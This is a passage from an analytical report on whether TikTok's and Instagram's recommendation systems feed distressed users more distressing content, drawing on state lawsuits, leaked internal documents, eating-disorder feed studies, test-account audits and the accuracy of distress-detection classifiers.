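Low moods often lift by themselves, and in the small model d goes back to 0.2 if the sad videos stop. Suppose a user's feed has settled at 35% sad videos, and then a bad day adds 0.3 to her low mood. The sad share is 24 percentage points higher in the next round, 9.6 points higher in the one after and 3.8 points higher in the one after that. If the videos had no effect on her mood, the extra sad videos would disappear after one round.

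The model also assumes, too optimistically, that past viewing stops affecting recommendations immediately. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, warns that systems may interpret "transient expressions of distress" as lasting interest. The feed could then keep showing sad videos after the user's mood has improved. She would probably skip more of them by then, but the Washington Post's data suggest that mental health videos take more skips to clear from a feed than videos on most other topics.

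Boredom works against both loops, because a bored viewer swipes sooner or closes the app. *Method for Mitigating Attention to Inappropriate Content Based on Attention Dynamics Model* (2025) uses an equation in which attention to a source stops growing once boredom and competition from other sources reach a limit. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), satisfaction fell as the feed became less varied. But the simulated users were language models reading video descriptions, so the simulation can't show how quickly a distressed person would get bored.

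Kuaishou's method of scoring each viewing against the user's own history should also slow the feed loop. Once most of that history consists of sad videos watched to the end, finishing another one is no longer unusual for that user, so it should get a lower score.

Users can also watch less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) proves, in a model of opinions, that people who cut back in response to a feed's influence can prevent or limit unwanted changes and still benefit from the platform. This only works if they notice the influence, which may be difficult when their mood changes gradually.

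The small model leaves out how much someone watches, which matters even if the mix of videos stays the same. At a sad share of 35%, a user who watches 20 videos sees seven sad ones, while a user who watches 400 sees 140. If low mood also keeps people on the app longer, the sad share alone will understate how much sad content they see.

Judging by the TikTok histories that Masood and colleagues collected, something seems to stop feeds from narrowing indefinitely for most people and most subjects. But the feeds of people who were already in a low mood may have been slower to change.

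## What TikTok's internal documents and state lawsuits say about filter bubbles

Outside researchers have to estimate how TikTok's feed responds to distressed users, but the company can check its own data. Some of what its employees wrote about this became public by accident.

In October 2024, after 14 attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years, states filed separate lawsuits accusing it of designing the app to addict young people and misleading the public about the risks. The states had signed confidentiality agreements with the company, so they redacted the internal documents they quoted. The redactions in Kentucky's complaint were faulty, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint at the state's request, but NPR also reviewed the redacted parts. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn,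 Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes them as mostly summaries of internal studies and messages.

In February 2025 Massachusetts filed a less redacted version of its complaint against TikTok, *Complaint and Jury Demand* (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2025), which quotes the company's documents at length. That August a North Carolina judge, Adam Conrad, unsealed that state's complaint and a video of clips from staff meetings. TikTok had asked him to keep the video sealed to protect employees' personal information, but he ruled that possible embarrassment did not outweigh the public's right of access (Duffy, *You never want to leave*, 2025). More court records became public in October 2026. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes staff warnings about issues including minors appearing in sexual content and loopholes in parental controls, both separate from the problem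 discussed here.

### What employees found on test accounts

For distressed users, the filter bubble that matters is a feed filled with repeated content on one theme. Massachusetts uses the term for a high percentage of repetitive videos on one topic, and TikTok employees used it for feeds full of negative videos. One TikTok document defined it differently, as a user seeing only "information and opinions that conform to and reinforce their own beliefs". That definition fits politics better than sadness, since a video about loss doesn't confirm an opinion.

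TikTok employees warned in a 2020 safety presentation that the app "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously". The company also used test accounts to see how quickly a feed would turn negative. One employee followed several accounts that posted about pain and sadness, and reported dropping into a negative filter bubble after 20 minutes. Another noticed many videos that mentioned suicide.

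The 20 minutes are close to what Amnesty International's researcher found in France, but that researcher only watched videos, while the employee began by following accounts, which is a deliberate request for more from them. The employee's result therefore shows how fast a feed can fill with sad videos, but not how much watch time contributed.

The same employee was in high spirits at the time but wrote that the density of negative content "makes me lower down mood". In terms of the two loops, this is a report of the feed affecting mood. It comes from one person who knew what the test was for, so Kelly and Sharot's experiment is much better evidence that negative material makes people feel worse. The employee did not say whether the lower mood led to longer viewing.

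Another document put the time at 30 minutes "of use in one sitting", apparently for users in general. Allyn and colleagues do not report how TikTok calculated this figure or which themes it covered. It might include feeds that narrow to football or cooking, and the viewing histories collected by Masood and colleagues suggest that such narrowing is common and usually temporary. The figure would be much more worrying if it covered only sad videos.

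In the North Carolina video, Ashlen Sepulveda, who worked in trust and safety until 2021, said that a feed's theme can also shift. In her example, a user who looks up fitness or dieting starts to see videos about losing weight, and soon the whole feed is peers discussing mildly disordered eating. The example starts with searches, so it too involves more than watch time. Nicholas Chng, who worked on risk detection, addressed misread interest more directly when he said that the things people find interesting "are not always the most healthy".

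### How TikTok described its recommender system

The Massachusetts complaint cites an internal presentation that describes the usual recommendation method, which is to show people videos that kept similar users engaged.

TikTok's documents describe this process as "content-neutral". One says that the algorithm "doesn't care about the content" and has no agenda. TikTok probably meant this to reassure people who feared political bias, but it is less reassuring for a distressed viewer, because a system that ignores what a video is about has no basis for treating a replay of a video about grief differently from a replay of a joke.

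The description also seems incomplete. Elsewhere in the complaint, the state quotes a 2024 TikTok privacy policy under which the company collects information about the objects and spoken words in videos and uses it for recommendations. By 2024, at least, TikTok could probably have recognised a run of sad videos if it had looked for one.

Massachusetts says that TikTok's engineers programmed the system to maximise "Timespent", and that a presentation from July 2022 set a goal for "staytime gain". Both fit the goals in "TikTok Algo 101", the engineers' guide that leaked in 2021. Yet TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said in April 2023 that its goal was "not to optimize and maximize time spent". A company can want people to stay longer without wanting them to stay as long as possible, so Chew's answer does not strictly contradict a goal of "staytime gain", but it would have left most listeners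 with the wrong impression.

These passages show that TikTok rewarded watch time, from which the problem would arise, and that some staff had seen feeds fill with negative videos. They do not show whether anyone at the company had connected the two, how much weight TikTok gave to watch time, or whether it ever checked if people in a low mood watched sad videos for longer.

### A reset that lasted 200 videos

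In 2023 TikTok introduced Refresh, a button that was supposed to give users a new For You feed, as if they had just joined. TikTok presented it partly as a way for vulnerable users to get away from what they had been seeing. According to an internal guide, the effect lasted for 200 videos, after which the system went back to using what it had learned before the reset. At the viewing rate Masood and colleagues recorded, a reset would wear off in less than a day.

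Massachusetts alleges that TikTok never told users about the limit. TikTok may have had a harmless reason for the limit itself, since a user who resets a feed on impulse may not want to lose years of learned interests. Messages from May 2022 suggest that the company did not want many people to use the reset button. A product director was worried about its effect on the business, and staff had to look for "ways to add friction to the user experience that might limit adoption". Others had to work out how to offer a reset that few people would use but that would still let TikTok credibly tell critics it was addressing their concerns.

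These messages are stronger evidence than the employees' test accounts because they concern a specific decision about a specific feature, and TikTok could easily disprove the 200-video limit if it were wrong. Hunton's *Massachusetts AG Unveils Internal TikTok Documents in Lawsuit Alleging Child Addiction Strategies*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, describes a more drastic proposal that TikTok's leaders also rejected, a feed without personalisation. Such a feed would have ended the feed loop completely, but users would have lost everything else that personalisation does for them.

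### Gaps in moderation

Kentucky's complaint also describes how posts that break the rules get through. Software usually does the first check, for pornographic, violent or political content. Human moderators look at a video only after it reaches a certain number of views, and these later reviews often miss certain types of content. TikTok's studies found self-harm videos that had gained more than 75,000 views before the company removed them.

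TikTok's public figures gave a different impression. For April to June 2021, it said that 94.2% of the posts it removed in its category for suicide, self-harm and dangerous acts were taken down before any user complained. That percentage leaves out posts TikTok never removed. Suppose 150 posts break a rule, and TikTok removes 100 of them, 94 before anyone reports them. The published rate would be 94%, even though a third of the posts would still be on the app. Employees knew about the problem, and one document called the company's metrics "largely misleading" because they left out "the content that we miss".

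TikTok calls the share of rule-breaking videos it misses the leakage rate. The Massachusetts complaint gives a leakage rate of 33.33% for sexual harassment, but the rates for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders are still blacked out. Even if TikTok caught every violation, the melancholy clips and dieting videos that break no rule would remain. To space those out, a platform has to know what they are about, and TikTok wrote that having more people label videos was possible but "requires large human efforts".

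### Quotations and the states' readings of them

The most widely repeated number from Kentucky's complaint is about habit formation, not sad content. TikTok found that new users reach what it calls a "habit moment" when they have watched 260 videos in their first week, according to AP's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The company used this finding in presentations about keeping users. Kentucky concluded that an average user "is likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes.

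That conclusion goes well beyond TikTok's finding. The state reached 35 minutes by assuming that every video lasts eight seconds, which puts 260 videos at just under 35 minutes. At 15 seconds each, they would take 65 minutes. TikTok's threshold is also 260 videos over a whole week, or about 37 a day, and coming back to an app regularly is not the same as addiction. The threshold applies to videos on any subject, whether or not they are sad.

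Massachusetts makes similar leaps, some of them better supported:

| Subject | What TikTok's staff wrote | What Massachusetts concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | A presentation set a goal for "staytime gain" | The system keeps people watching for longer than they would otherwise choose |
| Refresh | The reset lasts for 200 videos | TikTok designed the feature to be ineffective |
| Moderation | Public metrics omit what moderators miss | TikTok deceives the public about how much harmful material remains |

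The first conclusion matters most for watch time, but the quotation supports it least, since people may also watch longer because the videos have improved. The messages about limiting the use of Refresh make the second conclusion more convincing. The third follows fairly directly from what employees wrote.

TikTok disputes these allegations. Its spokesman Alex Haurek said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits and parental controls. PetaPixel's *Newly Unsealed Videos Shows TikTok Staff Worrying* (2025) quotes the company as calling the North Carolina video "a shameful attempt to distort an open internal conversation" about safety from TikTok's early days.

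Some of this defence is fair. The safety presentation dates from 2020, before TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos. Safety teams exist to raise concerns, and it would be more worrying if a company's staff never wrote them down. The states also chose the quotations to win lawsuits. But the Refresh documents are harder to dismiss as old, because they concern a feature TikTok launched in 2023. Amnesty International's more recent tests also produced sad feeds about as quickly as the employee's did.

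Readers can't judge the charge of cherry-picking without the full documents, and TikTok has often opposed their release. In a Utah case about its livestreaming service, TikTok fought to keep large parts of 28 paragraphs secret, but the judge allowed redactions in only ten, according to Route Fifty's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used* (2025).

### The lawsuits in December 2026

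No court has yet decided whether TikTok's use of watch time leads it to show distressed users more distressing content. Alabama's case might have come closest to a ruling on that question. The state claimed that TikTok traps children in filter bubbles of increasingly intense content about whatever holds their attention, according to Claims Journal's *First US Trial Against TikTok* (2026). The trial was due to start on September 28, 2026, and would have been the first against the company in the litigation over teenagers' wellbeing.

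TikTok settled Alabama's lawsuit just before the trial began. It will pay the state $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar agreements (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Everett (2026), in *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026*, puts the total at up to $300 million. Teenagers in Alabama will be able to choose a feed without personalisation, much like the one TikTok had earlier rejected, and will see prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. These terms could weaken the feed loop for those who use them, but the settlement does not establish that the loop harmed anyone.

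On September 10, Judge Cory Liu ruled for Texas without a jury, finding that TikTok had intentionally misled the public about its safety standards, as Stan reported in *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents* (2026). The ruling covers TikTok's claims about moderation and about Restricted Mode, a setting that was supposed to keep mature content away from children, according to Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content*. It supports the general complaint that TikTok overstated how safe the app was, but it doesn't address filter bubbles. A judge can find that TikTok misled the public by comparing its promises with what children could see, without examining how the system ranks videos. The court has not yet set the penalty.

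In March 2026, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube. TikTok had settled every case selected for trial against it, so the jury did not assess its feed or its documents. Meta has since settled with most of the states.

Elsewhere, judges have let cases continue without deciding the facts. Conrad refused to dismiss North Carolina's lawsuit. Carolina Journal's *Business judge will not throw out NC suit against TikTok* quotes him reasoning from the condition "If the State's allegations are true". TikTok appealed to the state's supreme court. In May 2026, a judge also allowed the Massachusetts case to proceed. Massachusetts argues that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling harm young people "irrespective of the content delivered", according to Insurance Journal's *TikTok Must Face Massachusetts Lawsuit Alleging It Harms Young Users* (2026).

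There is probably a legal reason for that wording. TikTok argues that Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A state has a better chance of getting past this defence if it leaves the content out of its argument. But the harm from misread watch time depends on the content as well as the design, because the same ranking rule can show one person more football and another more videos about grief. A state that leaves out content could win without a court considering what the second person was shown.

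Other states raise filter bubbles directly. The DC Attorney General (2024) accuses TikTok of hiding and downplaying their risks, and the Vermont Attorney General (2024) calls them "an unaddressed harm". In October 2026, New York added allegations about secret experiments on teenagers, and Arizona sued. Wisconsin followed on November 19, accusing TikTok of knowingly using features that harm children (Jachim, *Wisconsin AG suing TikTok for damaging youth mental health*, 2026). Rhode Island sued four days later, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha sues TikTok for addictive design and deceptive safety claims* lists the recommendation algorithm first among the features the state considers harmful.

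A state would need more than quotations to test the mechanism in court. New Jersey has asked a judge to make TikTok hand over detailed data on user engagement, and accuses the company of contradicting itself about whether the data exists, according to Law360's *NJ Says TikTok Is Withholding Key Child Usage Data*. If the records include how long each person watched each video, experts could check whether long views of sad videos led TikTok to recommend more of them. They would also need some measure of mood to find out whether distressed users were affected most.

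## How much more distressing content vulnerable users are shown

To find out whether vulnerable people see more distressing content, researchers need to know both how a person feels and what that person's feed has shown. Platforms usually lack the first kind of data and psychologists the second. Meta combined the two for Instagram by surveying teenagers, and psychologists at the University of Melbourne combined them for TikTok by asking people to donate their viewing histories.

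### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then sorted by hand a sample of the posts those teenagers had seen on Instagram over three months. Reuters revealed the study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle carried the full story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

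The researchers counted "eating disorder adjacent content", meaning posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram doesn't ban such posts. They made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of what it showed the others.

The unhappier teenagers also saw more posts that Meta classes as "mature themes", "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" or "suffering". These posts made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers.

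The 223 teenagers in this group were just under a fifth of the 1,149 in the sample. If everyone saw the same number of posts, the group would have received about 43% of all the body-focused posts. Across the whole sample, body-focused posts would have averaged 4.7% of the posts seen, and it would be hard to tell from that average that one group was seeing more than twice that percentage.

Meta asked teenagers how they felt after using Instagram, which makes the difference harder to interpret. A girl who was content with her body until she saw a lot of these posts would also be in the unhappy group. Others may have gone looking for the posts. The researchers acknowledged this possibility and wrote that they could not "establish the causal direction of these findings".

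Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said the study supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She may be right, but the published figures don't separate posts that Instagram recommended from posts by accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow.

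Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not very surprised, because Meta had built the tools to catch posts that break its rules and had only recently begun work on a detector for sensitive posts that don't. Any limit that relied on the old tools would therefore have missed almost all of this content.

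Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer products. He cited its plan to align what minors see with PG-13 film standards, and said it had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers since July 2025. Such a cut would narrow the gap in body-focused posts only if Meta can now detect the posts its tools used to miss.

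### TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared a month of TikTok videos from 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people, 1.03 million videos in total. About three-quarters of the people with eating disorders had anorexia. A diagnosis defines the vulnerable group more firmly than Meta's question did. The videos from that month can't have caused illnesses that began before it, though older videos might have contributed.

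Griffiths and colleagues found large differences in all four kinds of video they looked for:

| Type of video | Increase for people with eating disorders | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 146% | 2.5 times |
| Exercise | 142% | 2.4 times |
| Dieting | 335% | 4.4 times |
| Promoting eating disorders | 4,343% | 44 times |

The last figure is so large partly because healthy people see hardly any such videos. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute numbers for 42 people with eating disorders, probably the same 42, since the share with anorexia also matches. They received an average of 5,871 videos in a month, 39 of which had hashtags promoting eating disorders. If a healthy person received 44 times fewer of these, that would be about one a month.

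The number of videos also varied widely around the average of 39. Half the participants received 13 or fewer, and the most anyone received was 157. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could identify videos only by their hashtags. They also left out about a quarter of the videos they identified, because those had hashtags for both promoting eating disorders and recovering from them.

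Recovery videos were more common, at 139 a month, but participants who received more of them also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.81 after allowing for how many videos they received in total. The researchers separately examined 250 posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as comparisons of weight. Someone who lingers on recovery videos because she wants to get better could therefore be causing her feed to show her more videos that promote eating disorders. The correlation alone can't establish this, because the researchers didn't examine which kind of video came first.

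In 2024 the team reported that people whose feeds leaned further towards the four kinds of video had more severe symptoms, but in 2026 they found no link between symptoms and either recovery videos or videos promoting eating disorders. These findings could both be right. The 2026 study had only 42 people, so it could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.4 or more, and the 2024 result also covered appearance, dieting and exercise videos.

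In *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the wider research, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) suggest that the feeds differed because TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time. Heavier use wasn't the reason, because the two groups used TikTok about equally, although those with eating disorders found it harder to stop. Likes didn't seem to explain the difference either, because people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to be shown them.

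This is plausible, but likes may matter more than the comparison suggests. Suppose a healthy person receives 100 dieting videos and likes 5% of them, while a person with an eating disorder receives 435 and likes 6% (the like rates are invented). The system gets five likes from the first person and 26 from the second, about five times as many, even though the like rates differ by only one percentage point. Likes could therefore help keep a feed full of dieting videos even if something else first filled it, and so could searches and follows.

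### How long mental health videos stay in a feed

In the Washington Post's 2025 analysis of donated TikTok histories, it took an average of 2.2 skips to cancel the effect of watching one mental health video in full, compared with 1.3 for a video about cats or politics.

If those averages applied to everyone, a topic would take up more of a user's feed whenever she finished more than a certain share of its videos and skipped the rest. That share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.3), or about 43%, for cats and 1 ÷ (1 + 2.2), or about 31%, for mental health. A user who finished four in ten videos on each topic would gradually see fewer and fewer videos about cats and more and more about mental health.

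The Post did not measure anyone's mood, so its figures can't show whether content persists more in distressed users' feeds than in other people's. Readers volunteered their viewing histories, according to the project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, and those already worried about their feeds may have been more willing to take part. TikTok's archive also leaves out presses on "Not interested", as iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports. Users probably pressed it on some of the videos they skipped, which would make skipping look more effective than it is.

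For some people, though, the persistence of these videos is a problem. One woman told the Post that she stopped using TikTok for a while because videos about obsessive-compulsive disorder were worsening her symptoms, and pressing "Not interested" no longer seemed to work. For the woman whose feed had led her to an ADHD diagnosis, about one video in 11 was about mental health. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that watching videos about romantic relationships also made mental health videos more likely to appear, so a user can bring them back without watching any.

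Some young people interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* said that apps kept suggesting posts about self-harm or eating disorders after they had recovered. One had found self-harm posts validating at 13, but they were still appearing years later, when they had become upsetting.

### Molly Russell's Instagram records

Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14, saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months. Of these, 2,100 related to depression, self-harm or suicide, or between 11 and 12 a day, according to *Molly's Inquest*, Molly Rose Foundation's day-by-day account of the 2022 inquest hearings. These figures cover only posts she responded to, so she probably saw more, and the distressing share of everything she saw could have been higher or lower.

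The count can't show how unusual her feed was, because nobody made the same count for other teenagers. It is also weak evidence about watch time, because saving, sharing and liking are deliberate.

The evidence about Pinterest, a site for collecting images, showed more clearly how a system can infer an interest. The company had emailed her a list headed "10 depression pins you might like". Its software had treated depression like any other interest and sent her more content about it even when she wasn't using the site. A Pinterest executive admitted at the inquest that the site had not been safe when she used it.

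### Four routes to the same difference

A distressed user could end up with three times as much distressing content as other people in at least four ways:

1. **Lingering.** She watches sad videos for longer, and the system recommends more.
2. **Searching and following.** She looks for such videos or follows people who make them.
3. **Friends.** People she knows post them or send them to her.
4. **Lowered mood.** She saw many sad videos for some other reason, and they made her distressed.

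Lingering is the only route in which the system misreads watch time, though more than one route can operate at once. Many users also explain their own feeds this way. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced disordered eating. Themes in their accounts included "View One, See More" and "Morbid Curiosity". However, the interviewees could only guess how TikTok used their watch time.

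Some of the difference would exist without any recommender system. In Kelly and Sharot's studies, people in a worse mood chose slightly more negative web pages. Each person's tendency to read negative pages was also moderately stable over five days, so some people may look for such material more than others do.

Following creators seems to have a limited direct effect on what TikTok shows people. About 90% of the videos most users see come from creators they don't follow, according to YPulse's *Once TikTok’s algorithm learns users’ vibe* (2025), which summarises another part of the Post's analysis. But following a creator can also lead TikTok to recommend similar videos by strangers. Searching can also have unintended results. In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, adults with current or past eating disorders describe looking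 for recovery content and being drawn into repetitive videos about weight loss and beauty, though they also found support on the same apps.

Exposure through friends is the hardest to assess, because neither Meta's figures nor the Melbourne team's count what friends posted or sent. Friends probably matter more on Instagram, which people use to keep up with them, than on TikTok. A teenager who worries about her weight may well have friends with the same worry.

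Experiments in which videos made people less satisfied with their bodies give some support to the route through lowered mood, but those effects were short-term. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain describe a study that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image, or the reverse. They consider the study much too small to settle the matter, and it measured how much the girls used TikTok rather than what they watched.

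In *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024) found that people who engaged more with appearance videos were recommended more of them, compared their looks with other people's more, and had more symptoms of eating disorders. This could be because the feed responds to engagement by showing more of these videos, which then harm the user, or because people with symptoms engage more to begin with.

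### How to separate the routes

The best test would be for a platform to measure users' mood, then randomly give half of them a feed that ignores watch time on sad videos. Random assignment would make searches, follows and friends about the same in both halves at the start. Suppose, hypothetically, that sad videos make up 10% of what distressed users see in the ordinary feed and 5% in the altered one, while other users see 3% in both. Watch time on sad videos would then account for five of the seven percentage points between distressed users and the rest. Measuring mood again at the end would show whether seeing fewer sad videos made anyone feel better.

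The sleep-reminder experiment used a similar method on a different subject. Luo and colleagues calculate that the campaign changed at most one in 400 recommendations to users in the boosted group, yet they could still measure its effects weeks later. A test with sad videos might therefore need only a small change to the feed, but it would have to include enough distressed users and a measure of mood, which the sleep-reminder experiment lacked.

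Researchers outside a platform can instead create matched accounts that differ only in watch time. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new TikTok accounts in the first week of January 2026. Each began with searches about depression or mental health and then went through 40 videos a day, without liking or following anything. The accounts followed one of three viewing patterns:

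| Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos | Mental health share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| About 32 seconds | About 7 seconds | About 45% |
| About 7 seconds | About 7 seconds | 16–20% |
| About 7 seconds | About 32 seconds | 11–13% |

All the accounts were shown similar amounts of mental health content on the first day. Neither friends nor a user's mood could have influenced the feeds, so only watch time can explain why they then diverged. Watching each mental health video for an extra 25 seconds raised these videos' share of the feed by at least 25 percentage points compared with watching all videos equally.

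The search phrases mattered much less. Half the accounts used phrases that expressed distress and half used phrases that asked for help, but both groups received similar numbers of mental health videos. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had asked for help received more supportive videos but still received potentially harmful ones. The researchers conclude that one search has a lasting effect on a feed even if the user then skips mental health videos. That is less certain, because every account they ran made a search, and mental health is a popular topic that might have appeared anyway.

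"Mental health" is also a broader category than distressing content. Much of what the researchers classed as potentially harmful was self-diagnosis or relentless positivity, and the AI model that sorted the videos made a fair number of mistakes. The result may not last. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok, many of the results no longer held.

Automated accounts like these show that watch time alone can fill a feed with videos on one subject. People seldom watch every video on a subject for an extra 25 seconds, so these tests can't establish how often this happens to them.

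If a platform's logs record why it showed each video, its engineers could also check whether each sad video in a distressed user's feed came from an account she followed, a search or a friend, and how much her past watch time added to its score. Vombatkere and colleagues tried something similar from outside TikTok by linking videos to users' earlier behaviour. But a video can have several such links, and none of them is necessarily the reason TikTok chose it. TikTok gives users explanations for its recommendations, but Masood and colleagues cite an audit that found many of them illogical.

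Even accurate logs could be misleading when one route leads to another. A user might linger on a sad video, receive several more, and then follow the person who made them. That creator's next video would be logged as coming from the follow, although the user might never have found the creator if the system hadn't responded to the lingering. In a randomised test, users whose feeds ignored lingering would be less likely to come across the creator, so comparing the groups would count those later videos as part of the effect of responding to it.

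## Detecting emotional vulnerability from behaviour

### Grouping users without labelling them

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, mental health videos soon made up nearly half the feeds of TikTok test accounts that lingered on them, even though these accounts had no moods to detect. A recommender system groups users who linger on the same videos, so it can treat distressed people differently without anyone labelling them as distressed.

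A recommender system represents each user and each video as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the simplest models, it predicts a user's preference for a video by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results (*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, 2025). Suppose each list has only two numbers. A football clip is (0.9, 0.1), a video about grief is (0.1, 0.9), and a teenager who has lingered on sad videos is (0.2, 0.8). Her score for the football clip is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and her score for the grief video is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74.

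The system learned these invented numbers by fitting them to what people watched. Nobody labelled the second number as related to sadness. Real embeddings can contain hundreds of numbers, and no single number has to correspond to a mood.

*Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers recovered private attributes from users' embeddings. Those researchers don't seem to have tested for distress. Since people in low mood tend to look longer at sad material, an embedding that predicts watch time well probably contains some trace of mood. But it groups people who linger on sad videos, whether or not they are in distress. That group could include a grief counsellor and leave out a depressed teenager who only watches football.

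Forbidding a "distressed" label would not remove this information. In an experiment, Beková and Alves identified films from the embeddings of their plot summaries. When they rewrote the summaries without titles, actors or other identifying names, identification became much harder, but comparing them with independently written summaries still often put the right film near the top of a list of thousands. Recommendations based on the rewritten summaries were also less accurate.

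### How a distress classifier works

A company that builds a classifier to detect distress has to define what it is looking for. It can then measure how often the software is wrong and decide what should happen to the people it flags. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) describes such a classifier, which looked for posts by people who might be suicidal:

1. The inputs were the words of the post, the comments below it, and details such as the time of day and the day of the week.
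2. The training labels came from posts that friends and family had reported, together with trained reviewers' decisions about them.
3. The software scored each new post by how closely it resembled posts that reviewers had judged worrying.
4. If the score passed a threshold, the post went to a human reviewer.

Early versions of Facebook's suicide-prevention classifier flagged too many people who were joking about homework, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). The team improved it by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had labelled harmless, which included many of these jokes.

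A video app could add searches, late-night use and replays of sad videos to the inputs. Without them, a classifier like Facebook's can't flag a teenager who replays a video about loss and writes nothing. The app would also need evidence of distress from outside the feed, such as questionnaire answers, to label its training data. If it labelled people as distressed because they watched sad videos, the classifier could predict those labels very accurately from watch time, but its predictions wouldn't show how people felt.

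### Accuracy in recent studies

Software can identify depression from language fairly well in favourable conditions. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled 43 studies of adults and found an average accuracy of 80%. Accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews, which a feed does not have, and 75% for answers to open-ended questions.

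Fisher and colleagues left out studies that relied only on social media posts, partly because many of them used the same posts to define depression and to predict it. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, add that software that rates emotional tone may not distinguish sadness from clinical depression.

Accuracy can also fall sharply on a new platform. For *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026), Pall and Yadav trained four models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. They measured AUC, roughly the probability that a model scores a post from a given category higher than a post from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On posts from the same collection as the training data, the models had an AUC of about 0.98. On Reddit, the two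 general-purpose models fell to about 0.64. The other two, which had already been trained on some or all of the Reddit test collection, fell to about 0.69 and 0.70. On Twitter, all four fell to about 0.60.

Part of this drop may come from the labels, because the researchers converted emotion tags into mental health categories, counting anger as stress, for example. Further training on a few hundred posts from the new platform raised AUC by an average of 0.216. A platform with good labels for its own users could therefore do much better than one that bought a ready-made detector.

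Phone data is closer to what a video app records. In *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2026) followed 103 pupils at three London schools for two weeks. The pupils answered daily questions about their mood, and an app recorded data such as location, background noise and app use. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 0.5. It is the average of sensitivity (the share of true cases a model catches) and specificity (the share of other people it correctly rules out).

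The model scored 0.77 for suicidal thoughts and between 0.67 and 0.71 for insomnia, eating disorders and general difficulties. In a separate group of 45 pupils, its scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. These results depended partly on the pupils' own answers about their mood, which a feed doesn't have. One of the automatic measures linked to suicidal thoughts was a pupil's average latitude, which may reflect where she lived or went to school more than how she felt. How often pupils used apps at night had no statistically significant link with suicidal thoughts.

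Other research on phone data gives similar reasons for caution. According to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, the typical study has about 60 participants, and only 2% of studies test their models on an outside group. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* followed people for a year and found that the data improved predictions for only some of them.

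In *Toward developing adolescent-centered machine learning methods to detect depression*, Campos-Castillo, Galinkala and colleagues (2026) point out that teenagers may express less emotion on social media than adults do, so detectors that look for emotional language may miss many who are at risk. None of these studies tested watch time on individual videos, so they can't show how much it would help detection.

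### One million teenagers

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when most people are not in distress. Suppose a platform has one million teenage users, 5% of whom are in acute distress, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In acute distress | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Not in acute distress | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
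| **Total** | **135,000** | **865,000** | **1,000,000** |

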